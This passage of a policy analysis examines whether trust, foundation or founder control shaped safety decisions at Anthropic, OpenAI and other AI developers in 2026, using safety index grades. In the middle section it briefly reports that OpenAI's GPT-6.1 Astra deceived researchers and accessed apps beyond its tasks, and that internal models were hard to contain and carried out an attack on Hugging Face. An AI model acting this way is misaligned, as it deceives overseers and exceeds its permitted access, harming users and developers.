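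Competition also affects what developers choose to build. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In the Future of Life Institute's index, several reviewers said this race, which OpenAI has also joined, risks an irreversible loss of control. Founders who are safe from dismissal may still believe they have to take part.

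### Decisions that gave something up

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made decisions that lost them revenue or time. The public record seldom shows whether the bodies that control the companies influenced those decisions.

| Decision | Who is known to have been involved | What it cost | Known role of the trust or Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the US Defense Department's terms, February 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | A contract worth up to $200 million, and a long dispute | None |
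| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, April 2026 | Management and trustees | About two months of general sales | Trustees reportedly encouraged it |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Management | An October launch | None |
| Anthropic delays training a recent model, disclosed November 2026 | Not public | Time, but the amount is not public | None |

The Defense Department wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors. Within hours after talks with Anthropic broke down, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department and said it had secured similar limits. In June, Axios described Anthropic's dispute with the department as unresolved.

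This refusal gave up revenue to protect people outside the company, although it also had commercial benefits. Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion earlier that month, and they valued it at $965 billion in its last funding round before the listing.

Anthropic's limits were also narrow. Krishan (2026) points out in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that they did not rule out AI-assisted targeting. Press reports linked Anthropic's technology to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that using it this way would not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

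Anthropic's leaders refused a powerful customer in February 2026, before the trust had gained its board majority and before the founders' Class F share existed. These protections therefore cannot explain the refusal, though having both now may make it easier for the leaders to refuse again.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. It identified thousands of these flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, and did not release Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public until June.

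The limited release of Mythos is the decision most clearly linked to Anthropic's trust, because the trustees reportedly encouraged it. But they had no power to order it, and there is no sign that management wanted anything else. A wave of attacks using Mythos would have brought lawsuits and regulation, so an ordinary company with patient owners might have limited the release too.

A slow release in mid-2026 is a poor measure of a company's own restraint, because the government also restricted releases that summer. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then launched it publicly on 9 July.

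After its own tests, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and it confirmed the decision on 28 September. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In testing, it had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

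Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI little revenue, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and already had a new flagship to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. Business customers would also have disliked a model that accessed their apps without permission, so shelving it may have helped profit as well as safety.

OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained the decision publicly. The Foundation's safety committee had the power to stop the release, but it is not known whether the committee asked for the decision or only heard about it. Managers might also have acted because they expected the committee to object, in which case the Foundation's power would have affected the decision without being used, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

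Five days after the listing, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, to allow more security work on a recent one. The delay is better evidence than the statement, but its length and cost are not public.

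### Looser promises and the limits of acting alone

Other decisions made it easier for Anthropic to continue development. In 2023 it promised to pause if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, but it removed that commitment in February 2026. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the safety index, told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider such a pause only if its competitors also paused. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that the company made the change because it no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense.

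Anthropic's earlier policy required its board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore should have had a chance to object, but nobody has published what they said. They did not yet have a majority of the board, so this does not show how they would use their present powers.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned their commitments. OpenAI left room to adjust its requirements if a rival behaved less carefully, and Nong said that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Outside shareholders cannot outvote Alphabet's founders, Mark Zuckerberg or the OpenAI Foundation, so shareholder votes did not force these changes. Competition is a more likely explanation, though some managers may have wanted more freedom.

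A serious argument for conditional promises is that the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a less careful one takes the lead. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. One of the index's reviewers warned that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The developers have instead endorsed slowing down together. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted it to be possible to slow or halt work on the most advanced models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also backed the idea of a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that no company agreed to move first, and that the companies' proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

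Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October listing documents as taking a similar position. The company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but it would not slow frontier development alone. He thinks the documents also play down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Refusing to slow down alone is compatible with what Anthropic's spokesperson said in November, since a company can hold back one unsafe model while still racing to build the next.

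### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

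Employees who knew what releasing these models could mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If the employees are right, using founder control to protect these executives from investors would not be enough to make them cautious.

The sources were anonymous, and Mills did not survey the staff, so it is unclear how many employees share these doubts. The companies had also not released the models in question. OpenAI pointed out that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

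A company that keeps a model private gives up sales, but this does not necessarily slow development, because the company can use the model for its own research. Keeping the model private does not remove the danger either. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Safety ratings by type of control

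For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators and asked seven experts to grade nine companies. The table covers the five discussed here. The last column shows each company's approximate average grade across the five domains other than governance, based on the number the index assigns to each letter grade.

| Company | Who controlled it in June 2026 | Overall grade | Overall score | Governance grade | Average without governance |
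|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust entitled to elect most directors, with no extra votes for founders | C+ | 2.66 | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | Foundation | C | 2.28 | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders | C | 2.01 | C− | 2.0 |
| Meta | Founder | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | 1.0 |
| xAI | Founder | F | 0.65 | F | 0.5 |

The two mission-locked companies scored highest, averaging 2.47, compared with 1.33 for the three under founder control. But the founder-controlled companies' scores differed by up to 1.36 points, more than the gap between the two averages. Google DeepMind's score was much closer to OpenAI's than to xAI's.

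This comparison is partly circular. One governance indicator measures whether a company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety above profit, so a mission lock can raise the grade directly. Without the governance domain, the ranking stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks to about 0.1 points.

The panel relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the institute's survey, while xAI did not. A company that disclosed little could therefore have scored worse than its practices deserved. The panel's evidence ended on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's listing.

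No company scored well on the dangers that mission locks are most meant to address. On existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks such as losing control of AI, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F. Reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy and scored higher mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers.

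Safety tests of the models partly match this ranking. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards held on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Meta was not among the four developers tested.

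That result divides the companies by type of control, but the US government had also restricted access to both of the models whose safeguards held. Officials' scrutiny might have led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen those safeguards regardless of who chose their directors.

Newer ratings from December 2026 also focus on models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could do well on it even if nobody at the company had the authority to stop a dangerous release. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker of how models behave when they act on their own. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst. A company's choice to publish its models' weights may therefore affect its ratings as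 much as its ownership does.

### Why these companies cannot isolate the effect of governance

Even if the two companies with a mission lock took the top two places out of five, that would be weak statistical evidence. There are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so if governance had no effect and the ranking were random, this result would occur one time in ten. Including the index's four Chinese and French companies would lower that chance to one in 36, but those companies work under different laws and mostly have less money.

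Selection is a bigger difficulty than chance, because founders choose their company's structure. Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to set up a trust and to pay for safety research. Anthropic's founders might have run a careful company with ordinary shares, and Musk might have run xAI much as he did even if it had kept its benefit status. The studies of dual-class shares have the same problem, but they can compare hundreds of companies, some of which changed structure.

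Other differences between the companies could explain the ratings. Google is far richer than xAI and has worked on AI for longer. Meta's main business is advertising, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which may pay more for reliability. Anthropic and OpenAI also have some of the strongest models, so they reach dangerous capabilities early and have more occasions to hold something back, while a developer whose models are a year behind might never face that choice.

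There are too few companies to adjust for these differences. A statistical model with a baseline and four independent characteristics can match any five scores exactly, even if none of the characteristics affects the scores. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan he would not speculate about whether the top three companies led because of their country, their wealth or their experience.

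Tracking each company's grades over time would help, but there is little data yet. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 index to C in summer 2026, while Google DeepMind's stayed at C. But the winter index already reflected OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization, so both grades describe the company after the change. For the summer index, the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel had a new member. Anthropic's founders received their extra votes too recently for any rating to reflect them.

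The effect of governance would be much clearer from minutes or testimony than from another set of grades, if they showed that management wanted to release a model, the trust or Foundation stopped it, and the company lost substantial revenue from the delay. Zico Kolter's testimony about delays at OpenAI comes closest, but he said that nobody had resisted them.

Regulation may soon make the effect even harder to detect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes a bill that would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and says this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If every developer has to meet the same standard, founder-controlled and mission-locked companies could behave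 alike for reasons unrelated to who controls them.
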